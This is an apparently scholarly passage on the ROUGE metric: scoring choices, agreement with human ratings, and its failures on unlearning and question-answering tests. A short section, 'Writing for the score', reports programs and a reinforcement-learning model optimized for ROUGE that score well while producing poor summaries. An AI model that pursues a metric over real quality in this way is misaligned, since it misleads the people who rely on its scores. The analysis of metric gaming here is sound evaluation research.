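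Recall has a different weakness when the reference is long. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) warns that ROUGE recall may reflect the sentence template more than the fact itself. It points out that TOFU's answers are wordy, while the answers to MUSE's knowledge questions are typically very short. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TOFU, a question about which genre an invented author mostly wrote in. The reference is "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired." If "Al-Hashim" counts as two words, the reference has 13 words, and the correct answer "Love Inspired" has a recall of only 0.15. A wrong answer that repeats the sentence but ends in "science fiction" has a recall of 0.85.

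The same score means different things on MUSE and TOFU. MUSE reports F1, which can be low because of extra words around a correct answer, while TOFU reports recall, which can be low because a correct answer leaves out the rest of the reference sentence. *GONE* and *Decouple to Forget* also report ROUGE-L recall, so comparing their figures with an F1 from elsewhere requires the same caution.

Shared software reduces some of this variation. Dorna and colleagues' toolkit, OpenUnlearning, runs both the TOFU and MUSE tests, and both projects now direct users to it for maintained code. Users choose the type of ROUGE score in a settings file. In the example that Dorna and colleagues print for MUSE's test of word-for-word reproduction, one line selects ROUGE-L F1 and another limits each output to 128 tokens, which truncates any longer answer.

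Koh and colleagues built their 2026 experiments on this toolkit and calculated ROUGE with version 0.1.2 of rouge-score, Google's Python package. Grusky tested the same version against Lin's software. Without stemming, all the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores matched, but the default ROUGE-L scores differed on 97% of the news summaries. The "rougeLsum" option, which splits texts into sentences, removed these differences. With stemming, 14% of the ROUGE-1 scores and 19% of the "rougeLsum" scores were wrong.

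The ROUGE-L problem matters less for unlearning than one would expect from the 97% figure. Answers in TOFU and MUSE are typically a single sentence or a short phrase, for which the two options give the same result. The options can differ on the longer passages in MUSE's word-for-word check, but treating the text as one string is reasonable there because the check measures whether the model repeats the passage in its original order. Grusky also found that the package's bootstrapping draws random samples without a fixed seed, so its overall scores can change slightly from run to run. The OpenUnlearning example avoids this by taking a plain average.

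Koh and colleagues name the package and its version, which most papers in Grusky's review did not. But they describe the TOFU score only as "ROUGE recall" and don't say in their software note whether they used stemming.

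## Agreement between ROUGE and human judges

Researchers compare ROUGE scores with human ratings of the same summaries to decide which ROUGE settings to trust, and how much to trust any of them. The earliest tests found very close agreement on some tasks. Later tests, with newer systems and different kinds of rating, mostly found weaker agreement.

### How researchers validate a score

A validation study needs a set of articles, several systems that have summarized all of them, and people who have rated the summaries. A correlation coefficient then measures how well the ROUGE scores agree with the ratings. Lin and Hovy used Spearman's rank correlation, and two other coefficients are common. Pearson's r measures how close the pairs of numbers come to a straight line:

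r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a ROUGE score, y is the matching human rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Kendall's τ (tau) uses only the order of the scores. It counts how often ROUGE and the human judges prefer the same member of a pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

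A Kendall's τ of 0.5 means that three quarters of the pairs are in the same order, and coin tosses would give a τ of 0 on average. Kendall's τ is usually lower than Pearson's r on the same data, so comparing the two is misleading.

Researchers apply these coefficients at two levels, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, define as follows:

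- **System level.** Average each system's ROUGE scores and human ratings over all the articles, then correlate the averages.
- **Summary level.** For each article, correlate the ROUGE scores and ratings of the different systems' summaries, then average these correlations over the articles.

The two levels can give very different results. In this invented example, three systems summarize two articles, and people rate the summaries from 1 to 5.

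| System | Article 1: ROUGE | Article 1: rating | Article 2: ROUGE | Article 2: rating | Average ROUGE | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.40 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.45 | 4.0 |

The systems' average ROUGE and human scores rise together, so the system-level r is 0.996 and τ is 1. But on article 1, the summary that people liked best has the lowest ROUGE score, and r is −0.5. On article 2, r is 0.5, so the average summary-level correlation is zero. Ranking these systems by ROUGE gives the right order, but using it to pick the better of two summaries would often give the wrong answer.

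### Lin's tests on the DUC data

Lin's 2004 study tested 17 ROUGE measures at the system level: ROUGE-N for n from 1 to 9, ROUGE-L, ROUGE-W, and three versions each of ROUGE-S and ROUGE-SU with different limits on the gap between words. The human ratings were coverage scores from DUC 2001, 2002 and 2003. The table gives Pearson correlations for three of the measures, with one reference per item and without stemming or stop-word removal.

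| Task | Systems | Rated summaries per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Set of articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Set of articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
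| Set of articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

ROUGE agreed almost perfectly with human judges on summaries of single articles in 2002. For ten-word summaries, ROUGE-L reached a correlation of 0.97 with the judges' scores but ROUGE-2 reached only 0.75, probably because a ten-word text has only nine bigrams and few of them match.

Correlations were much lower for sets of articles, and with so few systems, some of these correlations could be due to chance. According to Lin, a correlation must exceed 0.632 for 10 systems, 0.532 for 14 and 0.468 for 18 to differ significantly from zero. ROUGE-L exceeds the threshold in 2003 but not in 2001 or 2002.

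Lin suggested that ROUGE correlated weakly with human judges on 100-word summaries of article sets because few summaries were rated, about 30 per system in two of the three years. That can't be the whole explanation. The 2001 task also had 200-word and 400-word summaries, with the same 29 rated summaries for each of 14 systems, and ROUGE-L with several references reached correlations of 0.81 and 0.82 on them. At 100 words it reached only 0.56 with three references. Removing stop words raised ROUGE-1's correlation on the 100-word summaries from 2001 from 0.48 to 0.86.

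These results justify using average ROUGE scores to rank a dozen or so news summarizers of that period, especially on single articles, but not to judge individual summaries. The comparison also used only human coverage scores, which are much closer to ROUGE recall than a reader's overall opinion is.

### 192 versions of ROUGE

Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, criticized the reliance on coverage. Coverage ignores the order of a summary's contents, so scrambling its clauses could in theory leave its score unchanged. Comparing ROUGE with coverage alone could also favour ROUGE's recall variants.

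At DUC in 2004, assessors had also graded the summaries from A to E on seven points of linguistic quality. Graham converted these grades to percentages, averaged them with the coverage scores, and used the result as the human rating. Graham compared this rating with 192 variants of ROUGE, which combined eight ways of counting matches, with or without stemming, with or without stop words, three measures (recall, precision or F), and either the mean or the median over a system's summaries (8 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2).

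The system-level Pearson correlations between ROUGE variants and human judgments ranged from 0.293 to 0.786. The best variant was mean ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and without stop words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, reached 0.797, but the difference was not significant. Mean ROUGE-L recall with stop words and without stemming reached 0.42, while ROUGE-L precision without stop words reached 0.70.

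The winning variant may not be the best in general, since Graham picked it from 192 candidates on a single year's data, and about 80 of them were not significantly worse than any other. The result also depends on which human rating is used. Mean ROUGE-2 recall, without stemming or stop words, correlated at 0.91 with coverage alone but at 0.58 with linguistic quality alone.

The choice of variant also changed how systems ranked. Graham used the best variant to rescore the 12 systems that Hong and colleagues had compared. DPP moved from fourth place to first, and OCCAMS_V fell from second to seventh.

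### Newer systems and new ratings

The DUC systems were soon out of date, and CNN and Daily Mail articles became the usual test for summarizers. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, collected ratings for 25 recent systems on 100 of these articles. Eleven were extractive (they copied sentences from the article) and 14 were abstractive (they wrote new ones).

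Bhandari and colleagues broke each reference into short statements of fact, about 10 on average. Four crowd workers marked which facts a reader could infer from each summary. For a report on a football match, the facts included "Bayern Munich won 6-1" and "Bayern Munich is managed by Pep Guardiola", and one model's summary contained 7 of the 13. Unlike ROUGE, this method counts paraphrases, but it still measures how much of the reference's content appears in the candidate.

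In this test, ROUGE-2 recall agreed with people better than any of the other seven measures, both on the abstractive systems and on all 25 systems together. MoverScore and JS-2, which had led on data from 2008 and 2009, had correlations of only about 0.1 on the extractive systems. But when Bhandari and colleagues compared only the best few systems of both types, every measure agreed less with people, and some correlations became negative. They didn't test these results for significance, because a handful of systems gives very few data points. ROUGE-2 stayed reliable when they compared only abstractive systems.

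*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected broader human judgements. Three experts and five crowd workers rated 16 models' summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences form a whole), consistency (whether the facts agree with the article), fluency (whether each sentence is well written) and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content). The table gives the system-level Kendall's τ between the experts' ratings and ROUGE computed with 11 reference summaries per article.

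| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Relevance is the quality closest to what ROUGE is meant to measure. A τ of 0.24 means ROUGE-L and the experts ordered about 62% of the pairs of systems the same way, where guessing would give 50%. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that most of the models copied heavily from the article, which keeps the facts right and also produces matching n-grams. The higher figures for consistency therefore probably don't mean that ROUGE detects factual errors.

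The references were part of the problem. The experts gave them an average of 3.77 for relevance and 3.26 for coherence. Summaries made by copying an article's first three sentences got 4.14 and 4.16, and those from the best models did about as well or slightly better. The references were bullet points joined into a paragraph, and some included advertisements for other articles, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. A summary identical to such a reference would get a ROUGE score of 1 but a mediocre rating from the experts.

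The two studies differ partly because Bhandari and colleagues deliberately included articles with a range of scores, while Fabbri and colleagues picked theirs at random. Deutsch and colleagues think the random sample is closer to real use. The raters' tasks also differed. Bhandari's workers checked each summary for facts from the reference, while Fabbri's judges rated each summary against the article.

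### Small differences between systems

A correlation from 16 systems and 100 articles is an uncertain estimate. Deutsch and colleagues measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping over both the systems and the articles. On Fabbri's ratings, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2's system-level τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might rank anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly. Deutsch and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely and cite an earlier estimate of about 37% for the best systems of 2008 to 2011. On a 2008 dataset with 58 systems, the interval for τ was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

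These figures include pairs of systems that are easy to rank because one is much better. In practice, researchers mostly compare a new system with a slightly older one. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on the CNN and Daily Mail data was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. They then recalculated τ using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by 0.5 points or less.

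| Ratings | τ for all pairs | τ for pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.00 |

For score differences the size of a typical reported improvement, ROUGE-1 agreed with human judges about as often as expected by chance. This estimate is based on few comparisons, because only about a fifth of the 120 pairs among Fabbri's 16 systems were that close. The human ranking may also be partly noise, since 100 rated summaries per system may be too few for people to tell such similar systems apart. Either way, the data don't support treating a gain of half a point as progress.

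ROUGE ranked systems correctly when their scores differed by 5 to 10 points, and most of its overall correlation with human judgments came from these easy pairs. Deutsch and colleagues also think that steady small gains over several years probably mean systems are getting better, even if many of the individual improvements aren't real.

### Models that don't imitate the references

The rule that large ROUGE gaps are trustworthy failed with large language models. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems. BRIO was trained on many articles paired with reference summaries and had the best published scores. T0 was trained on many tasks using instructions, including summarization on the standard datasets. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was only asked to summarize the article in a given number of sentences.

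The test used 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from 2022, too recent to be in the older training data. Three people read the summaries of each article and chose the best and the worst, based on what they would want to see when browsing the web. The table shows how often a majority chose each system as the best. Ties were possible, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

| Articles | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
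|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| BBC | 20% | 30% | 57% |

Goyal and colleagues then calculated ROUGE on 500 articles from each of the standard test sets, which have references. GPT-3's ROUGE-L was 24.7 on the CNN articles, against 31.4 for BRIO, and 20.6 on the BBC articles, against 41.0. The 20-point gap on the BBC articles is far larger than the gaps that had been reliable among older systems, but it favors BRIO, whose summaries the judges liked less.

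BRIO had an advantage because it had learned to write like the references. In the BBC dataset, the reference is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset's creators removed from the article. A model trained on many such sentences learns their length and phrasing, and matching both raises its ROUGE score. GPT-3 had not been trained to imitate the references.

The evidence is limited because the raters judged different articles from the ones scored with ROUGE, as the 2022 articles had no references. The raters also disagreed often, and all three chose GPT-3 as the best on fewer than 30% of the articles. But GPT-3's lead of at least 20 percentage points in human preference on both sets is hard to reconcile with its ROUGE deficit of 7 to 20 points.

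Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, found that the ranking of models by ROUGE changed with the set of reference summaries. They also collected human judgements of language models' summaries in several genres beyond news and found weak or no correlation with the automatic scores. They recommend that evaluators report how much the scores vary with the references, as well as how well the scores correlate with human judgement.

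Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, in *Beyond N-Grams*, compared automatic scores with human ratings in eight languages and found that the agreement also depended on the type of language. This is plausible for a score that matches whole words, because in some languages a word can take many endings.

### Writing for the score

The correlation between ROUGE and human judgments is measured on systems built to write summaries, and it may not hold for a system built to get a high ROUGE score. *Older Versions of the ROUGEeval Summarization Evaluation System Were Easier to Fool* (Sjöbergh, 2007) demonstrates this with a program that modelled which words follow which in the source text and then chose words greedily to raise the expected score. Its summaries scored well, although human readers would not have considered them good.

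Schluter's search program could see the reference summaries and copied article sentences to match them. It scored more than 10 ROUGE points higher than a human summary, so a score above the human level doesn't show that a system writes better than people.

Developers have also used ROUGE to train models through reinforcement learning, which gives a model's outputs numerical rewards and makes high-reward outputs more likely. Fast-abs-rl, a 2018 model that selects sentences and rewrites them, was trained with ROUGE-L as its reward. In Fabbri and colleagues' study, it scored 38.1 on ROUGE-L, two points more than the rule that copies an article's first three sentences. But the experts rated its summaries 2.38 for coherence and 3.52 for relevance, compared with 4.16 and 4.14 for the rule.

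The reward may not be the only cause, since Fast-abs-rl also differs from the other models in design. RNES, another model in the study, was trained with a reward that combined ROUGE with a separate estimate of coherence. It scored 37.2 on ROUGE-L and 3.71 for coherence, which suggests that a second objective can limit the loss of coherence.

Summary-level correlation also matters more in training, because each reward applies to a single text. A good system-level correlation doesn't guarantee accurate rewards. Bhandari and colleagues found that either correlation can be higher than the other. On extractive systems, for example, MoverScore had a system-level correlation of 0.05 but a summary-level correlation of 0.74.

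### The case for ROUGE

Much of the case for ROUGE is that human evaluation is expensive and has problems of its own. Bhandari and colleagues paid crowd workers 15 to 20 cents per summary, and four workers rated each one. If each worker received that amount, rating 25 systems on 100 articles cost about $1,800. Rating them on all 11,490 articles in the test set would cost more than $200,000, while ROUGE can score the whole set in minutes.

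Scoring more articles makes the ranking of systems more stable. Deutsch and colleagues drew random sets of articles and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings by automatic scores agreed with one another at a τ of around 0.6 to 0.8 with about 100 articles, and close to 1 with the full test set. Human rankings from 100 articles reached at most 0.8 to 0.85. ROUGE also gives the same text the same score every time if the software and settings don't change, but a stable ranking can still be wrong.

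Some of the low correlations between ROUGE and human ratings may reflect unreliable ratings. In Fabbri and colleagues' study, the crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. The experts' agreement with one another was low at first (0.41, where 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.71 only after they discussed their disagreements in a second round.

Newer automatic judges are not always a safe replacement for ROUGE. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared human annotations with traditional scores, trained models and language models acting as judges, and found that the language models marked far too many or far too few errors.

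ROUGE is most useful for comparing versions of one system on the same data, with the same references and settings, when the scores differ by several points. Deutsch and colleagues recommend more human evaluation when the difference is half a point. All of these studies concern summaries, and researchers have had to test separately how well ROUGE matches human judgements of answers to questions and of unlearned models.

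## Shared words and shared meaning

Because ROUGE compares only wording, it can give a correct answer a low score and a wrong answer a high one. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false statements by language models, reports that both errors are frequent across several datasets and models.

Both errors matter for tests such as TOFU, where Maini and colleagues use ROUGE-L recall as a "surrogate for accuracy" because it still gives credit to an answer phrased slightly differently from the reference. We can check how well this works on one of their sample questions.

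### Five answers to one question

The question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The ten-word reference is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Maini and colleagues also had GPT-4 write a correct paraphrase and some wrong answers for a separate test, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to them. The table scores the paraphrase, one of those wrong answers ("primary literary genre is Romance") and three constructed answers.

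| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction | yes | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Historical Fiction | yes | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance | no | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance | no | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
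| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Science Fiction | no | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The figures assume software that splits "Montenegro's" at the apostrophe, so the paraphrase has nine tokens. Its longest common subsequence with the reference is "Carmen Montenegro genre Historical Fiction", five words long. Recall is therefore 5/10, precision is 5/9, and F1 is 0.53. Only two of the reference's nine bigrams occur in the paraphrase, "Carmen Montenegro" and "Historical Fiction", so ROUGE-2 recall is 2/9. (If the software treated "Montenegro's" as one word, ROUGE-L recall would drop to 0.4.)

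The wrong answer that keeps the reference's sentence but ends in "Romance" matches its first eight words. Recall is 8/10, precision is 8/9, and seven of the reference's nine bigrams match. This answer scores higher than both correct answers on all three measures. The wrong answer ending in "Science Fiction" scores even higher on ROUGE-L because it shares the word "Fiction" with the right answer.

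Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. F1 raises the short correct answer from 0.20 to 0.33, but the reworded wrong answer also gets 0.33, and the two tie on ROUGE-2 as well. No cut-off separates the correct answers in this table from the wrong ones. Maini and colleagues similarly warn that two answers with the same low ROUGE score can be very different.

The score does get one comparison right. The two reworded answers are identical except for the genre, and the correct one has higher recall, 0.50 against 0.30.

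### How much a wrong answer can score

Suppose that a reference has m words, that k of them state the fact the question asks for, and that the rest are a template, the sentence around the fact. A wrong answer that copies the template in order and changes only the fact matches at least m − k words:

recall of the wrong answer ≥ (m − k) / m

A correct answer that gives only the fact matches k words:

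recall of the bare correct answer = k / m

In the Montenegro example, m = 10 and k = 2, which gives 0.8 for "Romance" and 0.2 for "Historical Fiction". The wrong answer scores higher whenever the fact takes up less than half of the reference. If the wrong fact has as many words as the right one, the wrong answer is as long as the reference, and (m − k)/m is also the minimum F1.

Longer references make this worse. If two words carry the fact, a wrong answer can score 0.9 against a 20-word reference and 0.95 against a 40-word one. The formula also gives the 0.75 that "the SNP's new leader" scored against "The SNP's new treasurer", where one word of four carries the fact.

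In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o introduce a factual error into every sentence of reference film summaries, replacing as few words as possible. They then scored the altered summaries against the originals. ROUGE-L was still 81.61 out of 100. Their own factuality score, for which a language model splits a summary into single facts and checks each one against the story, fell from 95.42 to 40.81. They kept the changes small because newly written sentences would have lowered ROUGE for reasons unrelated to the errors. The experiment shows what happens to the scores when a wrong text stays close to the reference, but it doesn't measure how often models write such texts.

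### Kinds of mismatch

The table gives a short example of each common mismatch. It counts "Scotland's" as one word.

| Kind | Reference | Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | I am writing my paper in Vancouver | I am not writing my paper in Vancouver | no | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Opposite | Scotland's renewable energy output increased by 45% | Scotland's renewable energy output decreased by 45% | no | 0.86 | 0.86 |
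| Swapped names | Leeds beat Castleford by 26 points to 12 | Castleford beat Leeds by 26 points to 12 | no | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Changed number | Leeds beat Castleford by 26 points to 12 | Leeds beat Castleford by 26 points to 22 | no | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Synonyms | Her father worked as a doctor | Her dad was a physician | yes | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Padding | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | yes | 1.00 | 0.15 |

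The negation example comes from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020). Adding "not" lowers precision but not recall, because the answer still contains every word of the reference. The complete denial "It is not true that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" also has a recall of 1.00, and its F1 is 0.80. Both scores are higher than those of the correct paraphrase.

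Swapping two names, as in "the gunman killed police", doesn't change ROUGE-1, and it lowers ROUGE-L less in a longer sentence. Models also put the wrong name into otherwise accurate sentences. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a generated summary of a rugby report credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season, but the report credits Joel Moon. The model's sentence would match 9 of the 11 words in a reference that read "Joel Moon scored his first try of the season against Castleford", for a recall of 0.82.

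The sentence about Scotland is shortened from an example in *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020). The full sentence has 21 words, so replacing "increased" with "decreased" would leave a recall of 0.95 against the original.

Stripping word endings doesn't help with synonyms, because "doctor" and "physician" have different stems. The false answer "Her father worked as a baker" has a recall of 0.83 against the same reference, two and a half times that of the correct answer in the table.

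The padding example comes from *The Illusion of Progress*. Its recall is perfect but its F1 is low, as with the long-winded answer about Stuart McDonald. In that study, the most frequent ROUGE error was a low score for a correct but wordy answer, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3.

Gabriel and colleagues tested whether scores fall as errors accumulate. They took 500 pairs of articles and reference summaries from each of three datasets and put one, two or three errors into the summaries. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, errors in names and other entities lowered ROUGE-L slightly, from 9.32 to 9.10 on a scale of 0 to 100. Other kinds of error raised it to 9.55, so the least accurate summaries scored highest. These differences are small, and the figures don't carry over directly to question answering because the test compared each summary with the whole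 article instead of a reference answer.

Studies of errors made by models support the same conclusion. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) reports that ROUGE-L was best at detecting statements that a reader can't verify from the article. Such statements often contain words that aren't in the article. ROUGE-L did not detect errors about who did what. Wang and colleagues asked three people to check each sentence of 235 CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 239 BBC summaries against the article. The correlation between ROUGE-L and the share of correct sentences was 0.24 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.09 for the BBC summaries.

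### Long answers

Two good paragraph-length answers to the same question may share little beyond common words, whereas a reference of a few words limits what a correct answer can look like. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, examined ROUGE-L on ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Each question has about 12 human answers on average, and a candidate's score is its highest against any of them.

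Krishna and colleagues built a system that looks up Wikipedia passages and then writes an answer, and it had the best score on the public leaderboard. They compared it with two earlier systems of the same type, RAG and BART + DPR, and with answers that weren't meant to address the question.

| Answer | ROUGE-L (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| A human answer to some other question, picked at random | 16.2 |
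| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Copying the question beat both earlier systems. The question usually names the things a good answer discusses, and longer outputs tend to score higher on this dataset. The Montenegro question, "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?", shares four words in order with the reference, "Carmen Montenegro predominantly in", for a recall of 0.4. Repeating the question raises recall to 0.6, higher than the correct paraphrase's, because the second copy adds "genre of" after the first copy's "in".

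Random answers score well partly because any two English paragraphs share many common words in the same order, and partly because the answers are written in the forum's style. For a question about shielding electronics, an unrelated answer that begins by discussing fast lanes and slow lanes scored 19.4, while a real human answer scored 18.6.

The system's lead over the longest human answer was just as misleading. Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers a question with both answers and collected 203 ratings. The volunteers preferred the human answer in 68% of ratings and the system's in 14%, and called the rest a tie. They said afterwards that both answers were often fluent, but one eventually went off topic.

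The human answers score low against one another for two reasons. Open-ended questions, such as what causes traffic, have many good answers. People on Reddit can also read the existing replies before they write, so they may avoid repeating them. The second reason is specific to forums, so references written independently might agree more.

Most of Krishna and colleagues' volunteers were computer science students who often didn't know the subject. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, therefore hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose the better of two answers. Adding data from earlier studies gave them 3,478 comparisons. They then checked how often each of 12 automatic measures gave a higher score to the answer the person had chosen.

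ROUGE agreed with people's preferences in 43% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the source of the data, while guessing would give about 50%. The 58% was on the experts' judgements, where always choosing the longer answer agreed with the experts 68% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 80% of the time. The 43% came from comparisons between human and model answers. People usually preferred the human answer, so ROUGE tended to score the model answers higher. None of the 12 measures predicted preferences reliably.

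People weigh several qualities at once. The experts mentioned factual accuracy most often when they explained their choices, but ease of understanding was most often the deciding reason. A score that compares only wording can't be expected to predict such choices.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this difficulty. It noted that Xu and colleagues had no expert-approved references, and introduced a test of 1,618 questions in English and Chinese with references that experts had checked. Annotators picked out the key information in the reference and chose the answer that contained more of it, or declared a tie. This task should have suited ROUGE, which also measures how much of a reference an answer contains, but by wording instead of meaning. But ROUGE-1 matched the annotators' choice in only 52.6% of comparisons on average, while people who repeated the English task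 were right 73% of the time.

The low figure has two other causes. Fan and colleagues deliberately picked answers of similar quality, and GPT-4o, given the reference, reached only 57.5%. ROUGE also almost never gives two answers the same score, so it gets nearly every tie wrong. The result shows that ROUGE can't identify the better of two answers that are close in quality, but not that it would fail to separate a good answer from a very bad one.

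More recent work on long answers has moved away from reference texts. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of answers, then used nine quality ratings to model the preferences in a sample of about 5,000. Coherence and completeness best predicted which answer people chose.

### Where shared wording does follow meaning

ROUGE agrees better with human ratings when a question has one definite answer. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of 2,079 answers that seven language models gave to three kinds of question. The table gives the overall Spearman correlation between those ratings and ROUGE-L.

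| Dataset | Kind of question | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WikiEval | Factual questions written from Wikipedia pages | 0.56 |
| ASQA | Factual questions with more than one possible reading | 0.11 |
| ANTIQUE | Open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers | −0.08 |

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L did slightly better than GPT-4 acting as a judge, which reached a correlation of 0.51. The set has only 350 rated answers to 50 questions, but ROUGE-L's correlation was at least 0.44 for each of the seven models.

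The ASQA result suggests why the other two are so much lower. ASQA supplies short answers as well as long references, and a simple check for whether the short answers appear in the model's text had a correlation of 0.41, almost four times that of ROUGE-L. Both methods compare strings of letters, but the short answers contain the fact without the sentence around it. In the formula, k is close to m.

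Xian and colleagues also found that longer answers tended to get lower ROUGE-L scores, the reverse of what Krishna and colleagues saw on ELI5. Both findings can be true, because lengthening an answer that is shorter than the reference can add matching words, while lengthening one that already covers the reference mostly adds words that don't match. A length effect measured on one dataset therefore may not hold on another.

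Overlap is most reliable when the reference is short, contains little besides the fact, and the fact is usually written only one way. Names, years and titles often qualify. If the reference is "1813", an answer that gives only the wrong year scores 0, and any answer that includes the right year has a recall of 1.00, however the rest is phrased. Errors can still occur, since "two" doesn't match "2", a full name may not match a surname, and a list of guesses gets full recall if one of them is right.

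TOFU's references mostly fail the second condition because Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "detailed and self-contained" answers.

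## Cut-off scores that turn overlap into right or wrong

Some tests label each answer right or wrong instead of giving it a score between 0 and 1. An easy way to do this is to call an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score is above a cut-off, often an F1 of 0.3. The table shows two cases where this gives the wrong label.

| Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Verdict at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | 0.29 | wrong |
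| 12 May 1912 | 13 May 1912 | 0.67 | right |

The sentence about Paris has perfect recall but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 2/7. The false date shares two of its three words with the three-word reference, so its F1 is 2/3.

As with the answers about Carmen Montenegro, moving the cut-off doesn't help, because the correct answer "It happened on 12 May 1912" has the same F1 as the false date.

The cut-off also limits how long a correct answer can be. If an answer of n words contains the whole reference of m words in order, its recall is 1, its precision is m/n, and

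F1 = 2m / (m + n)

If a correct answer has n words and includes all m words of the reference in the same order, its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L F1 scores are both 2m/(m + n). This is above a cut-off t only if n < m(2 − t)/t. With t = 0.3, the answer can have at most 5 words if the reference has one word, and at most 16 if it has three. With t = 0.5, the limits are 2 and 8 words, so "It is Paris" is marked wrong when the reference is "Paris".

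### The origin of the 0.3 rule

The rule spread through research on hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used a model's uncertainty to predict whether its answer was wrong. To compute their measure of uncertainty, semantic entropy, they sampled several answers to the same question and grouped those with the same meaning. The entropy is low if nearly all the answers fall into one group and high if they are spread over many.

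To test the method, they needed to know which answers were wrong. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and CoQA (questions about a given passage), and counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3. They then measured the AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

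Kuhn and colleagues checked the rule by hand on 200 answers from each dataset. It agreed with the human verdict on 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. They also tried other rules:

| Rule | TriviaQA: marked correct | TriviaQA: AUROC | CoQA: marked correct | CoQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 | 82.4% | 0.767 |
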